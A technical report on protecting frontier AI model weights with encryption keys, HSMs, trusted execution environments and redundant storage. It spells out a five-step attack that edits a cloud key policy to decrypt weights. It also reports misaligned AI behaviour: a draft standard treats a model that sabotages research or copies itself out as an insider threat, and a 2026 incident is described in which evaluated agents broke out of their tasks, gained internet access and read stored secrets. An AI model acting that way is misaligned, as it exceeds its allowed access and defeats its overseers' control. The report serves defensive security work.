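# Key management and fault-tolerant storage for frontier AI model weights

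## Model weights, encryption keys and the failures to guard against

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Many developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, therefore sell access and keep the weights secret. The usual way to keep a file secret is to encrypt it, which makes it unreadable to anyone without the key. The key is a short number, so the developer has much less to protect, but it must not leak or get lost, and it must be available whenever a server loads the model. Engineers usually guard against loss by keeping spare copies of the key, but each copy increases the risk of theft.

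The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company has a model with 1 trillion parameters (another word for weights) at 2 bytes each, so the full set takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The company serves the model from three sites, each with 200 server groups. A server group is a set of machines whose AI chips together have enough memory for the whole model. Each of the 600 groups holds a full decrypted copy in memory while it runs, for a total of 1,200 TB of decrypted weights.

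### Why theft is final

Much of the cost of making a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, from the weights themselves.

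Once a thief has copied the weights, the developer has no control over that copy. The thief can run it without monitoring or usage limits. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the thief can also remove the safety training the developer added before release. The developer cannot cancel a stolen model as it would a stolen password. RAND counts at least one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

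The large size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. Copying 2 TB of weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the same transfer takes 185 days. But a 256-bit encryption key, a common size, passes through the capped link in about a quarter of a millisecond, and a person can write it on a slip of paper.

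*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights with research ideas. Such ideas can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and are hard to contain because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories. An encryption key is just as easy to carry off, but nobody needs to know it, and it can stay inside a handful of devices. Encrypting the weights is worthwhile only if the key stays in those devices.

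### Three ways to fail

Security engineers distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and machines can read the weights, integrity means that nobody has changed them without permission, and availability means that the model loads when someone needs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, sets all three as objectives. In the example, any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

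Suppose an administrator copies the key and sells it to someone who already has the encrypted checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from a poorly guarded backup. The buyer decrypts the checkpoint on his own machines. All 600 of the company's server groups keep answering requests and no file is missing, so the company may not find out for months that confidentiality has failed.

Integrity fails if an intruder replaces the checkpoint with an altered one, which may contain a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Server groups load the altered file as they restart, and customers may not notice. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, treats malicious modification and sabotage as dangers separate from theft, and observes that a backdoor planted for use in wartime does not affect the company's profits in peacetime. That weakens the commercial case for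 defending against it. Encryption alone does not prevent tampering, because anyone who can use the key can also encrypt an altered file.

Model weights can become unavailable without an attack. For example, a power cut might stop one site for ten minutes. When the power returns, 200 server groups start up and request the decryption key, but the machine that supplies it is still down. The encrypted checkpoint is intact on local disks, but the servers cannot decrypt it, so a third of the company's capacity stays offline.

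RAND covers only the first of these dangers, theft. It acknowledges that integrity and availability matter but leaves them out of scope. Its security levels, which others in the field use as a benchmark, therefore measure resistance to theft, and a system could reach a high level and still lose its only key in a fire.

### From the master key to a running model

The standard arrangement, envelope encryption, uses two kinds of key. The company encrypts each checkpoint with a data key (in the standards, a data encryption key or DEK). It then encrypts the data key with a master key (a key encryption key or KEK) and stores the encrypted data key beside the checkpoint. Because the master key encrypts only other keys, each a few dozen bytes long, it can be kept in a small, slow, well-protected device. The company can replace the master key by re-encrypting the data keys, without re-encrypting the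 2 TB checkpoint.

That device is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant machine that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. A key management service (KMS), the software that decides who may use which key, usually sits in front of it. RAND asks for a key management system starting at the second of its five security levels.

Two more mechanisms protect the data key at the server that receives it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's own operating system cannot read. An attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code is running on which device. It lets the KMS tell an approved server from an impostor, but it cannot show that the approved code is free of faults.

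Put together, one server group loads the model like this:

1. It reads the encrypted checkpoint and the encrypted data key from storage.
2. Its hardware produces an attestation, which the group sends to the KMS along with the encrypted data key.
3. The KMS compares the attestation with a list of approved code and checks that this group may have this key.
4. The HSM decrypts the data key with the master key, which never leaves the device.
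5. The data key travels over a protected channel into the TEE, where the server decrypts the 2 TB.

Simpler systems omit attestation and rely on the server's account credentials, so anyone who steals those credentials can obtain the data key.

### Copying the file and copying the key

The company can now keep many copies of the encrypted checkpoint, such as one at each site, one with a cloud provider and one on tape in a vault. Each extra copy makes losing the checkpoint less likely. It barely helps a thief, who would have 2 TB of data that can't be read without the key.

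A stolen encrypted file remains a risk because nobody can recall it, and the thief can keep it for years in the hope that its key leaks. Replacing the master key after the theft does not help, because the old data key still opens the stolen file.

Extra copies of the key increase the risk of theft. If the company puts the same master key into an HSM at each of the three sites, any one of those HSMs can decrypt every checkpoint, and an attacker can target the least secure one. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 38 ways to steal weights, and warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. RAND is referring to copies of the weights, but the argument is stronger for a master key, which may protect many checkpoints.

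Route Fifty's *If crypto keys aren't protected, they can't protect data* (2011), a trade-press article on key guidance from the US standards institute NIST, warned that a poor password on the keys can expose everything they protect. By that reasoning, a count of copies should also include every administrator account and backup card that leads to the master key. NIST is still revising its guidance. Barker and Barker (2025), a sixth revision released for comment in December 2025, now discusses keys for key establishment and keys for key storage separately.

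None of this protects the 600 server groups once they are running. Each group then holds the decrypted weights in memory, so an attacker who can read that memory needs no key. Key management limits which machines can decrypt the weights, but protecting those machines afterwards requires other measures.

### Losing the key for an hour and losing it for good

A company might want to keep only one copy of the key because extra copies are dangerous. The consequences of that choice depend on what kind of loss follows.

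In a temporary loss, the key still exists but servers cannot get it. Server groups already running carry on because they have the weights in memory. Groups that crash, or that engineers restart for an update, stay down until the key service returns. An hour-long outage might keep a few groups offline on a quiet day, or the whole site after a power failure that hit both the servers and the key service.

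Permanent key loss is sometimes deliberate. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's current guidance on wiping storage, includes a method called cryptographic erase. BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, summarises the method as destroying the key so that the encrypted data is unrecoverable. A company that accidentally loses its only master key gets the same result. Every data key under the master key becomes useless, and so does every checkpoint, however many copies there are. While some server groups are still running, engineers might be able to copy the weights from memory and encrypt them under a new key, but a system that stops thieves from exporting weights should stop engineers too. If the weights can't be recovered, the company has to train the model again.

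A sound design therefore needs some second way to the master key, and the rest of the subject is largely about what form it should take. The main terms are these:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Key holder | Any component that has a master key, or a share of one, and can use it |
| Replica | A key holder with a full copy of the master key |
| k-of-n threshold | A division of a key into n shares, such that any k can use it and fewer than k learn nothing |
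| Failover | Passing work from a failed component to a standby, by hand or automatically |
| Fail closed | To refuse service when the system cannot check a safety condition |
| Epoch | A counter that rises at each change of leader or membership, so that other components can refuse outdated key holders |
| Lease | A permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it |
| Rollback | Returning a component to an older, validly signed state, for example one from before an administrator revoked a permission |
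| Common-cause failure | One fault or attack that hits several supposedly independent components at once |

### Who the attackers are

How much effort a company should put into protecting a key depends on who wants it. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker a system should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions of these attacker classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), which include rough upper limits on the people, time and money for a single operation.

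| Level | Attacker class | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million |
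| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, with state resources | $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion |

RAND is more cautious about what the top level can achieve. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim as much. The levels rest on expert judgement from 32 interviews, and the experts disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are best read as a shared vocabulary for threats, and RAND says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime. The levels also involve a choice between the three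 properties, and at SL5 RAND puts security well ahead of availability and rules out any way of recovering a lost key.

No developer is known to have reached SL5, the highest security level. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The task force behind the SL5 draft hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

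RAND's scheme first addresses insiders at SL3, with employees in mind. Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself, because a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat". Their draft has no measures specific to it yet, though they expect defences against states to address much of this threat.

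An incident in July 2026 is reason to take this category seriously. According to OpenAI, several of its models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, gained internet access and entered third-party systems. Their tasks called for none of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's own internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Reading a secret from a compromised system is far easier than extracting a key from an HSM, so the incident is not evidence that agents could extract one. It shows why a master key should be stored separately from ordinary credentials. If an encrypted copy of the weights already exists somewhere less well guarded, a model that can read the key doesn't need to get 2 TB past a bandwidth cap.

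OpenAI responded by deactivating the model, encrypting it and cutting off research access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. Most key-management plans do not mention this use of encryption. The model can run again only if a person or system with access to the key decrypts it.

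## Encrypting a checkpoint and storing copies of it

A company can afford many copies of a checkpoint, provided that the files are useless without the data key and that a server can detect any change to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by an AI security company and a model developer, assumes strong encryption. On that basis it allows the encrypted weights to sit in ordinary cloud storage, which is less secure than the environment that runs the model. For each new checkpoint, the company in the example would take these steps:

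1. A cryptographic module generates a random 256-bit data key for this checkpoint only.
2. The encrypting machine cuts the 2 TB file into chunks of 64 MiB (about 67 million bytes).
3. The machine encrypts each chunk separately and adds a tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The tag also covers the chunk's position and the checkpoint's version.
4. The machine lists all the encrypted chunks in a manifest, and an HSM signs the manifest with a separate signing key.
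5. An HSM encrypts the data key with the master key, which engineers call wrapping.
6. The company copies the chunks, the manifest and the wrapped data key to each storage location. It decrypts one copy as a test and then deletes the unencrypted original.

The deletion at the end matters because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, a leftover unencrypted copy may be easier to steal.

### Why the machine encrypts in chunks

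AES-GCM is the usual choice for encrypting the chunks. AES is a cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a method of applying it to longer messages. For each message, the machine picks a nonce, a number it must never reuse with the same key. It joins the nonce to a counter, encrypts the result with AES, and flips each bit of the first data block where the corresponding output bit is 1. It then adds one to the counter and repeats the process for the next block. At the end, it computes the tag from the key and the encrypted blocks.

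Without the tag, an intruder who flips one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An intruder who knows the file's layout could reverse the sign of chosen weights without reading them. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of recommended controls, advises encrypting weights "to ensure confidentiality and integrity". Encryption alone provides only confidentiality, so the advice holds for methods that include a tag, such as AES-GCM.

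The NIST standard for AES-GCM, SP 800-38D (Dworkin, 2007), limits each message to 2³² − 2 blocks (2³⁹ − 256 bits, or about 68.7 GB) because the block counter has only 32 bits. In a longer message, the counter would start again and the software would reuse earlier masks. The example checkpoint is about 29 times the limit, so it must be split into at least 30 messages.

Encrypting the checkpoint as thirty large messages would comply with the standard but make loading awkward. A server should not use any of a message's data before checking its tag, which covers the whole message, so the server would have to hold up to 68.7 GB of unused data at a time. With 64 MiB chunks, it can check each chunk in about 13 milliseconds at 5 GB per second, and if one is damaged, it fetches only that chunk again. The checkpoint then has 29,803 chunks, whose nonces and tags add less than 1 MB in total.

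### Whether large weights exceed the cipher's limits

A second limit applies if the machine picks its nonces at random. Dworkin then allows at most 2³² encryptions per key (about 4.3 billion), counted across every machine that uses the key. This keeps the chance of a repeated nonce below one in 4.3 billion.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that because "weights are very large", a key is more likely to exceed such limits here than in other uses of encryption, especially if the same key encrypts many models. They give no figures, but the answer depends mostly on the size of the chunks:

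| Chunk size | Chunks in 2 TB | Full encryptions allowed per key |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 29,803 | 144,111 |
| 1 MiB | 1,907,349 | 2,251 |
| 4 KiB | 488,281,250 | 8 |

With 64 MiB chunks, the company could encrypt a new 2 TB checkpoint every hour for a year under one key and reach only 6% of the limit. With 4 KiB chunks, a common block size in storage systems, the ninth checkpoint would exceed it. The warning therefore applies to encrypting the whole file as one message or combining small chunks with a long-lived key, but not to a sensible design.

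The total volume of data matters too. AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, whereas truly random masks would occasionally repeat, and an attacker could in theory exploit this difference after enough blocks. The standard estimate of the attacker's advantage is q²/2¹²⁹ for q blocks. A 2 TB checkpoint has 125 billion blocks, so the estimated advantage is about 2 in 10¹⁷.

The better reason to use a new data key for each checkpoint is that a leaked key then decrypts only that checkpoint. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same master key.

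The machine can also count its nonces instead of picking them at random. Dworkin exempts 96-bit counted nonces from the 2³² limit and suggests using 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits for the count. Counting becomes unsafe if a restart resets the count. Suppose the machine loses power at chunk 12,000 and restarts its count from zero with the same data key but a newer version of the weights. It now encrypts different data under nonces it has already used. Anyone who has both sets of files can cancel out the masks and see where the two versions differ. They can probably also work out a secret value inside GCM that lets them forge tags. Dworkin calls unique nonces "almost as important as the secrecy of the key" and requires that a power failure not cause a repeat. For a checkpoint, the simplest precaution is to discard the data key after any interruption and start again with a new one,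 which takes a few minutes.

NIST is revising the standard but has not yet published draft text, and the 2007 edition still applies. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two workshops saw the 2³² limit as a significant problem, because busy systems may have to change keys often. In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes a wider variant, wGCM, with 256-bit blocks and 192-bit nonces, and asks whether 2⁶⁴ encryptions per key would be enough. The revision will also remove tags shorter than 96 bits. A company that uses 128-bit tags and 64 MiB chunks need not wait for the revision.

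### Detecting changes to the stored files

AES-GCM can include extra data in the tag without encrypting it. For each chunk, the machine puts in the checkpoint's version and the chunk's position, such as "version 8, chunk 412 of 29,803". When a server loads the chunk, it supplies the values it expects, and the check fails if they differ. This catches many alterations, but not all:

| What an intruder does in storage | What catches it |
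|---|---|
| Flips bits in a chunk | The chunk's tag |
| Swaps two chunks | The tag, because it covers the position |
| Inserts a chunk from another checkpoint | The tag, because the key and version differ |
| Deletes the last hundred chunks | The manifest, which lists every chunk |
| Encrypts altered weights with a stolen data key | The signature on the manifest |
| Puts back a complete older checkpoint with its manifest | Only a check on the version |

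The manifest is needed because every server group that loads the model receives the data key. Anyone who breaks into one of the 600 groups could use that key to produce altered chunks with valid tags, but could not sign a new manifest, because the servers have only the public half of the signing key, which can check signatures but not make them. The manifest should list a cryptographic hash of each chunk, which nobody can match with different data. Listing the GCM tags instead would not work, since someone who knows the data key can build a different chunk with the same tag. At 32 bytes per hash, the list comes to just under 1 MB.

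A signature does not show that the weights were sound when the company signed them. If an intruder alters the model during training, the company will encrypt and sign the altered version. The signing key therefore needs its own approval process, and the people in charge of it must not be the ones who run the storage.

An old checkpoint is harder to detect than an altered one. Suppose the company discovers a backdoor in version 7 and replaces it with version 8. An attacker who can write to storage puts version 7 back, along with its manifest and wrapped data key. Every tag and signature is valid, because the company made them all. The servers need another way to determine which version is current. For example, the KMS could refuse to unwrap the data keys of withdrawn versions, or each server's signed configuration could state a minimum version. An attacker may also tamper with that record,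 perhaps by restoring the KMS from an old backup.

Operators sometimes have good reason to return to an earlier version, for instance if version 8 gives poor answers. Switching off the check to do this would be a mistake. If each manifest carries a release number that always rises, the company can instead give the old chunks a new signed manifest with the next number.

### Full copies or erasure coding

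The simplest plan is to keep a full copy at each of the three sites. This takes 6 TB, and the company can lose any two copies. Erasure coding needs less space. Software cuts the encrypted file into, say, 10 data pieces of 200 GB each and computes 4 parity pieces of the same size. Any 10 of the 14 pieces are enough to rebuild the file, so the company can lose any four. The total is 2.8 TB, or 1.4 times the original.

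Suppose each copy or piece has a 1% chance of being lost before anyone repairs it, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three copies is one in a million, and the chance of losing five or more of the 14 pieces is about one in 5.4 million. Erasure coding is therefore safer under this assumption, and it uses less than half the storage.

The assumption fails when a whole site burns down. If the company spreads 14 pieces over three sites, at least one site holds five or more, and losing that site leaves at most nine of the ten pieces needed. Adding a fifth parity piece brings the total to 3 TB and puts five pieces at each site. Ten pieces would then survive the loss of a site, but the company couldn't lose any more. If it instead kept a full copy at each of the three sites, it would still have two copies after losing one site.

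Erasure coding also makes loading depend on the network. A site with five pieces has half of what it needs and must fetch another 1 TB from elsewhere, which takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and can't be done if the links are down. Erasure coding saves about 3 TB, a fraction of one large hard drive, so it makes sense to keep a full copy of the model in service at each site. Erasure coding suits an archive. For a thousand old checkpoints, it would cut storage from 6,000 TB to about 3,000 TB.

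Neither copying nor erasure coding affects confidentiality as long as the company encrypts the file first. Erasure coding alone does not hide the data, because the data pieces are usually plain slices of the file. It should not be used to split a key, since each slice would reveal part of the key. If a piece is altered, the rebuilt chunks fail their tag checks, but the tags do not show which piece is at fault. The manifest should therefore include a hash of every piece.

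### Replacing the master key or encrypting again

Companies replace master keys on a schedule or after a suspected leak. They then need to rewrap only the data keys under the new master key. The manifest's signature stays valid if the manifest leaves out the wrapped data key. Rewrapping the keys for a thousand checkpoints is quick because each checkpoint has only one small record to update.

Deleting the old master key too soon is risky because a tape in a vault still carries the old record. If the company deletes the key and a fire then destroys the other copies, nobody can read the tape.

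Encrypting the checkpoint again with a new data key takes more work than rewrapping the old key. The encryption takes 400 seconds at 5 GB per second, and the company then has to send 2 TB to every site, replace the tapes and destroy the old files. During the process, one more machine holds the decrypted weights. Only this slower method helps if the data key has leaked, a nonce has repeated or someone finds a weakness in the cipher, because rewrapping doesn't change the data key or the encrypted chunks.

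If a master key leaks, rewrapping the data keys under a new master key is enough only if the thief never obtained a wrapped data key. A wrapped key is stored beside every copy of the checkpoint, and a thief who took one can unwrap it with the leaked master key. Unless the company can rule this out from its access logs, it should treat the data keys as leaked too and encrypt the checkpoints again with new ones.

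### Stolen files and quantum computers

A thief can keep an encrypted file until he is able to decrypt it, which security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later." Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways decryption could become possible, including a later breach of the KMS, advances in codebreaking, and quantum computers.

The company can protect a stolen copy of the checkpoint against a later break-in by destroying every key it holds that could open that copy. Encrypting the checkpoint again with a new data key lets the company destroy the old one, whereas rewrapping the old key does not help. The thief may also have taken the old wrapped key, so the company must move everything else to a new master key and then destroy the old master key, including every backup.

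A large quantum computer could break public-key encryption such as RSA and elliptic-curve methods. AES with a 256-bit key is much safer, because the best known quantum attack on it still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. The stored files are therefore reasonably safe if the company encrypts the chunks with AES-256 and an HSM wraps the data key with AES-256.

Public-key encryption often protects the data key in transit. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the server creates a temporary public key and the KMS uses it to encrypt the data key before sending it. Someone who records this exchange today and also steals the checkpoint could recover the data key once a suitable quantum computer exists. To prevent this, the company should use a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, preferably combined with an elliptic-curve method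 so that an attacker has to break both. A company that wraps stored data keys with RSA should replace that as well. Neither change protects an exchange that has already been recorded, so the company should also issue new data keys after the switch for checkpoints that will stay valuable for years.

Signatures are less urgent. An attacker with a future quantum computer could forge a manifest, but only servers that still trusted the old signing key would accept it. The company can re-sign its manifests with a post-quantum method before such a computer exists.

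### What ETSI requires

The European standards body ETSI has published one of the few standards that cover both protecting and recovering AI systems. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), also known as TS 104 033, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters for storage:

| Subject | Strength | What the platform has to do |
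|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Shall | Keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit |
| Backup and recovery | Shall | Be able to back up and recover system configuration and other data needed for system recovery |
| Interrupted training | Shall | Restore training to the point where the fault occurred |
| Integrity | Should | Offer a cryptographic check that models are unaltered before use |
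| Hardware-bound decryption | Should | Support decryption only on a platform with a designated AI accelerator |

The backup requirement does not mention finished weights or encryption keys. "Other data" could include them, but a platform that backs up only its configuration could also claim to comply. ETSI also recommends a service that records a model's origins, such as its training data, and issues a signed or hashed "proof manifest" for them. ETSI does not specify the manifest's format, so a company still has to design its own list of chunks.

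Hardware-bound decryption limits what a thief can do with a stolen file, because he would also need the designated machine. ETSI calls it very useful in edge computing, where models run on devices near the user instead of in a central data centre and a model provider may want only designated devices to decrypt its model. The specification also describes a unique key that the manufacturer sets permanently in each accelerator, which a platform can use to protect other keys. If the only usable copy of a data key depends on such a chip, the checkpoint becomes unreadable when the chip fails, however many copies of it the company has. The company in the example could bind a separate copy of the data key to each server group and keep the copy wrapped by the master key as the permanent record. When an accelerator fails, the KMS can then issue the data key to its replacement.

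## Choosing where the master key lives and who may use it

Anyone who can use the master key can unwrap the data key of every checkpoint. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance led by the US National Security Agency, advises companies to keep the encryption keys for model weights in an HSM. For archived releases, it also recommends a vault or HSM so that nobody can reach both the keys and the encrypted model in one place. An HSM makes the master key very hard to copy, but it still unwraps a data key for any caller that the KMS approves, so the company has to decide who runs the KMS and who can change its rules.

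### Three places to run the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three arrangements. The company can use its cloud provider's KMS, run a KMS on its own machines, or run one inside the TEE that serves the model.

| Where the KMS runs | Who can decrypt | What the company must build | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cloud provider, in the company's account | Approved servers, anyone who can edit the key's policy, and possibly the provider | Very little, since some cloud services can already check attestations | An attacker takes over an administrator's account or the provider |
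| On the company's own machines | Approved servers and whoever controls those machines | Key storage, a secure network link and software that checks attestations | The company's software has a flaw, or the link to the servers breaks |
| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The approved program in that TEE | Key storage and a way to keep the key through a restart | A restart erases the key, or a flaw in the program exposes it |

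The cloud KMS is the most convenient option, and a company with a small security team would probably make more mistakes building its own. RAND similarly says that for login systems below SL3, home-made software is more likely to add weaknesses than to remove them. From SL3 upwards, however, RAND wants encryption keys kept on dedicated devices that the company does not share with other organisations. Cloud providers commonly share machines among customers, so an ordinary cloud KMS may not qualify, though an HSM reserved for one customer might.

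Running its own KMS protects the company against a dishonest or compromised cloud provider. But its engineers then have to do work the provider would otherwise do, including checking attestations, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is hard to do correctly. If the software accepts a forged attestation, it releases the data key to an impostor. The KMS also has to communicate with the servers over an outside network, and if that connection fails, no server group can start.

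### How a policy edit leads to decryption

Without a KMS, a thief has to obtain the key itself. With one, he only needs permission to use it, and an administrator can grant that permission in seconds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate this with a model owner on Amazon's cloud service, AWS:

1. An attacker takes over the owner's administrator account.
2. He finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage.
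3. He looks up which master key in the AWS KMS protects them.
4. He edits that key's policy to give himself permission to decrypt.
5. He asks the KMS to decrypt, and it does.

This attack succeeds because one account can reach both the encrypted files and the key's policy. The attacker doesn't need to extract the master key from the HSM or break the cipher.

A stricter key policy would not stop an attacker who can edit it. If the policy releases the data key only to servers that attest to running the company's approved program, he can delete that condition, or add his own program to the approved list and have it copy out the weights.

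Withdrawing his permission afterwards stops further requests but does not take back the data keys he has already unwrapped. At ten milliseconds per request, he could unwrap the data keys of a thousand checkpoints in ten seconds, so he would have them all even if the company noticed and restored the policy a minute later.

Anyone who can change the policy, directly or indirectly, can therefore give themselves the right to decrypt. Suppose the example company's policy names only the approved server program and no human users. Five administrators can edit the policy, three help-desk employees can reset those administrators' logins, and two engineers maintain the script that writes the policy. All ten could obtain the weights, but a review of the policy alone would not identify any of them.

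Experts told RAND that some organisations give "break glass" access to people in technical operations, the legal department or law enforcement for emergencies or compliance. This access sometimes includes all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly concerned about it because it bypasses other defences and some of the people who have it know little about security.

Running the KMS on the owner's own machine stops an attacker from changing its rules through the cloud account, but whoever administers the KMS can still change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the benefit when they say this setup "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". The attacker now has to break into a second system, which helps only if the two systems have different administrators and separate logins. The company gains little if the same single sign-on account opens both.

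### Keeping the key inside the TEE

RAND's requirements for keys become stricter with each security level:

| Level | What RAND asks for |
|---|---|
| SL2 | All keys are in a key management system, and using a decryption key requires authentication |
| SL3 | Keys are on dedicated devices, and at least two people approve each update to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Where confidential computing is available, a TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and only the TEE stores it |
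| SL5 | Nobody can recover a lost key, and models in production run in HSM-like devices that hold the weights themselves |

Confidential computing uses TEEs to protect data while a program works on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's wording for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. With this design, no administrator outside the TEE handles the key, and the key never crosses a network.

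The requirement is hard to apply to a large service. If each of the 600 server groups generated its own key and never shared it, the company would need 600 differently encrypted copies of the checkpoint, which would take up 1,200 TB, compared with 6 TB for one copy at each site. If one TEE instead passed its key to the others, the key would no longer stay in the TEE that made it. RAND does not say whether that is acceptable.

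Some TEEs have no persistent storage, so a key held in their memory is lost when they restart. Saving the key to disk would put it outside the TEE, and encrypting it first would require a second key that also survives the restart. Some hardware solves this by giving the same program the same secret number each time it starts, which the program can use to recover its key. If the hardware ties the number to the program's exact version, any update changes the number, so engineers have to transfer the key to the new version before switching to it.

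Where the hardware offers neither storage nor a repeatable secret, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, though they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. In the example, a ten-minute power cut would erase every key held this way at the site. Without copies elsewhere, the company would lose those keys permanently, but a copy outside the TEE would break RAND's SL4 rule.

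Moving the key from an HSM to a TEE may also weaken its physical protection. RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attack, but noted in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics chips did not resist it. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial designs still exclude physical attacks from the threats they address. Their SL5 draft calls for AI chips with a separate secure component for keys that the host machine cannot access. They advise companies to involve chip makers early because such features take years to develop.

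The company in the example should therefore keep its master key in HSMs that it controls and let the TEEs hold only data keys. This does not meet RAND's SL4 requirement as written, but a restart then erases only one server group's copy of a data key, which the KMS can replace. A flaw in the model-serving program also exposes only one checkpoint's key, whereas it could expose every checkpoint's key if the master key were in the same TEE.

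For SL5, RAND recommends devices that run the model without ever releasing its weights, but it knew of no existing implementation in 2024.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers often choose an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is a device or program that stores keys and encrypts with them. An accredited laboratory tests it, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with its Canadian counterpart, issues the certificate. The standard has four levels, which differ mainly in how operators log in and how the module resists physical attack:

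| Level | How operators log in | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No login required | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | By role, such as "administrator" | Tampering leaves visible marks |
| 3 | As a named individual | A strong enclosure, with keys erased if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | As a named individual, with a second proof of identity | Tamper detection on all sides, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

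Encryption Consulting notes that FIPS 140-3 also adds tests at the higher levels for non-invasive attacks, such as working out a key by measuring the device's power use without opening it.

For a master key, Level 3 is a sensible minimum because someone who steals the HSM should not be able to open it and read the key. But the certificate covers only the module, not the KMS policy, the administrators or the servers that send requests. In the AWS example, even a Level 4 HSM would have carried out the attacker's decryption requests.

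The certificate must also match the exact software or firmware version in use, not just the product family, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide. An urgent security update can therefore take an HSM outside its certificate until the manufacturer has the new version validated. A company that has promised customers certified hardware should decide in advance which updates it would install immediately, and these should include any that fix a flaw that exposes keys.

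It is unclear which level would be enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, but leave open whether that is enough or whether companies need equipment that the NSA certifies for government use. For other equipment, they defer to existing government frameworks. For SL5, RAND asks for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has no such level. RAND adds that the standard may not be sufficient and recommends seeking advice from national security agencies.

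An HSM that the company bought a few years ago may be certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the last day these modules could count as active for new systems. Their certificates then move to a Historical List, whatever their level. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, though existing modules keep running. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* likewise says that existing installations do not automatically become unusable.

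For a private developer, the change matters mainly in government contracts and audits. It does not make an HSM easier to break into. The company can keep its existing devices while it plans their replacement. When it buys new ones, it should ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate and check the module's current entry on NIST's list.

### Requiring two people and separating their jobs

Any policy editor acting alone can obtain the weights, so the company should require a second person to approve each edit, a practice known as dual authorization. Thiergart and colleagues call for it in sensitive operations on protected models and their keys, partly because private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments can. For operations on weights, their draft requires at least one of the two people to have its highest level of clearance.

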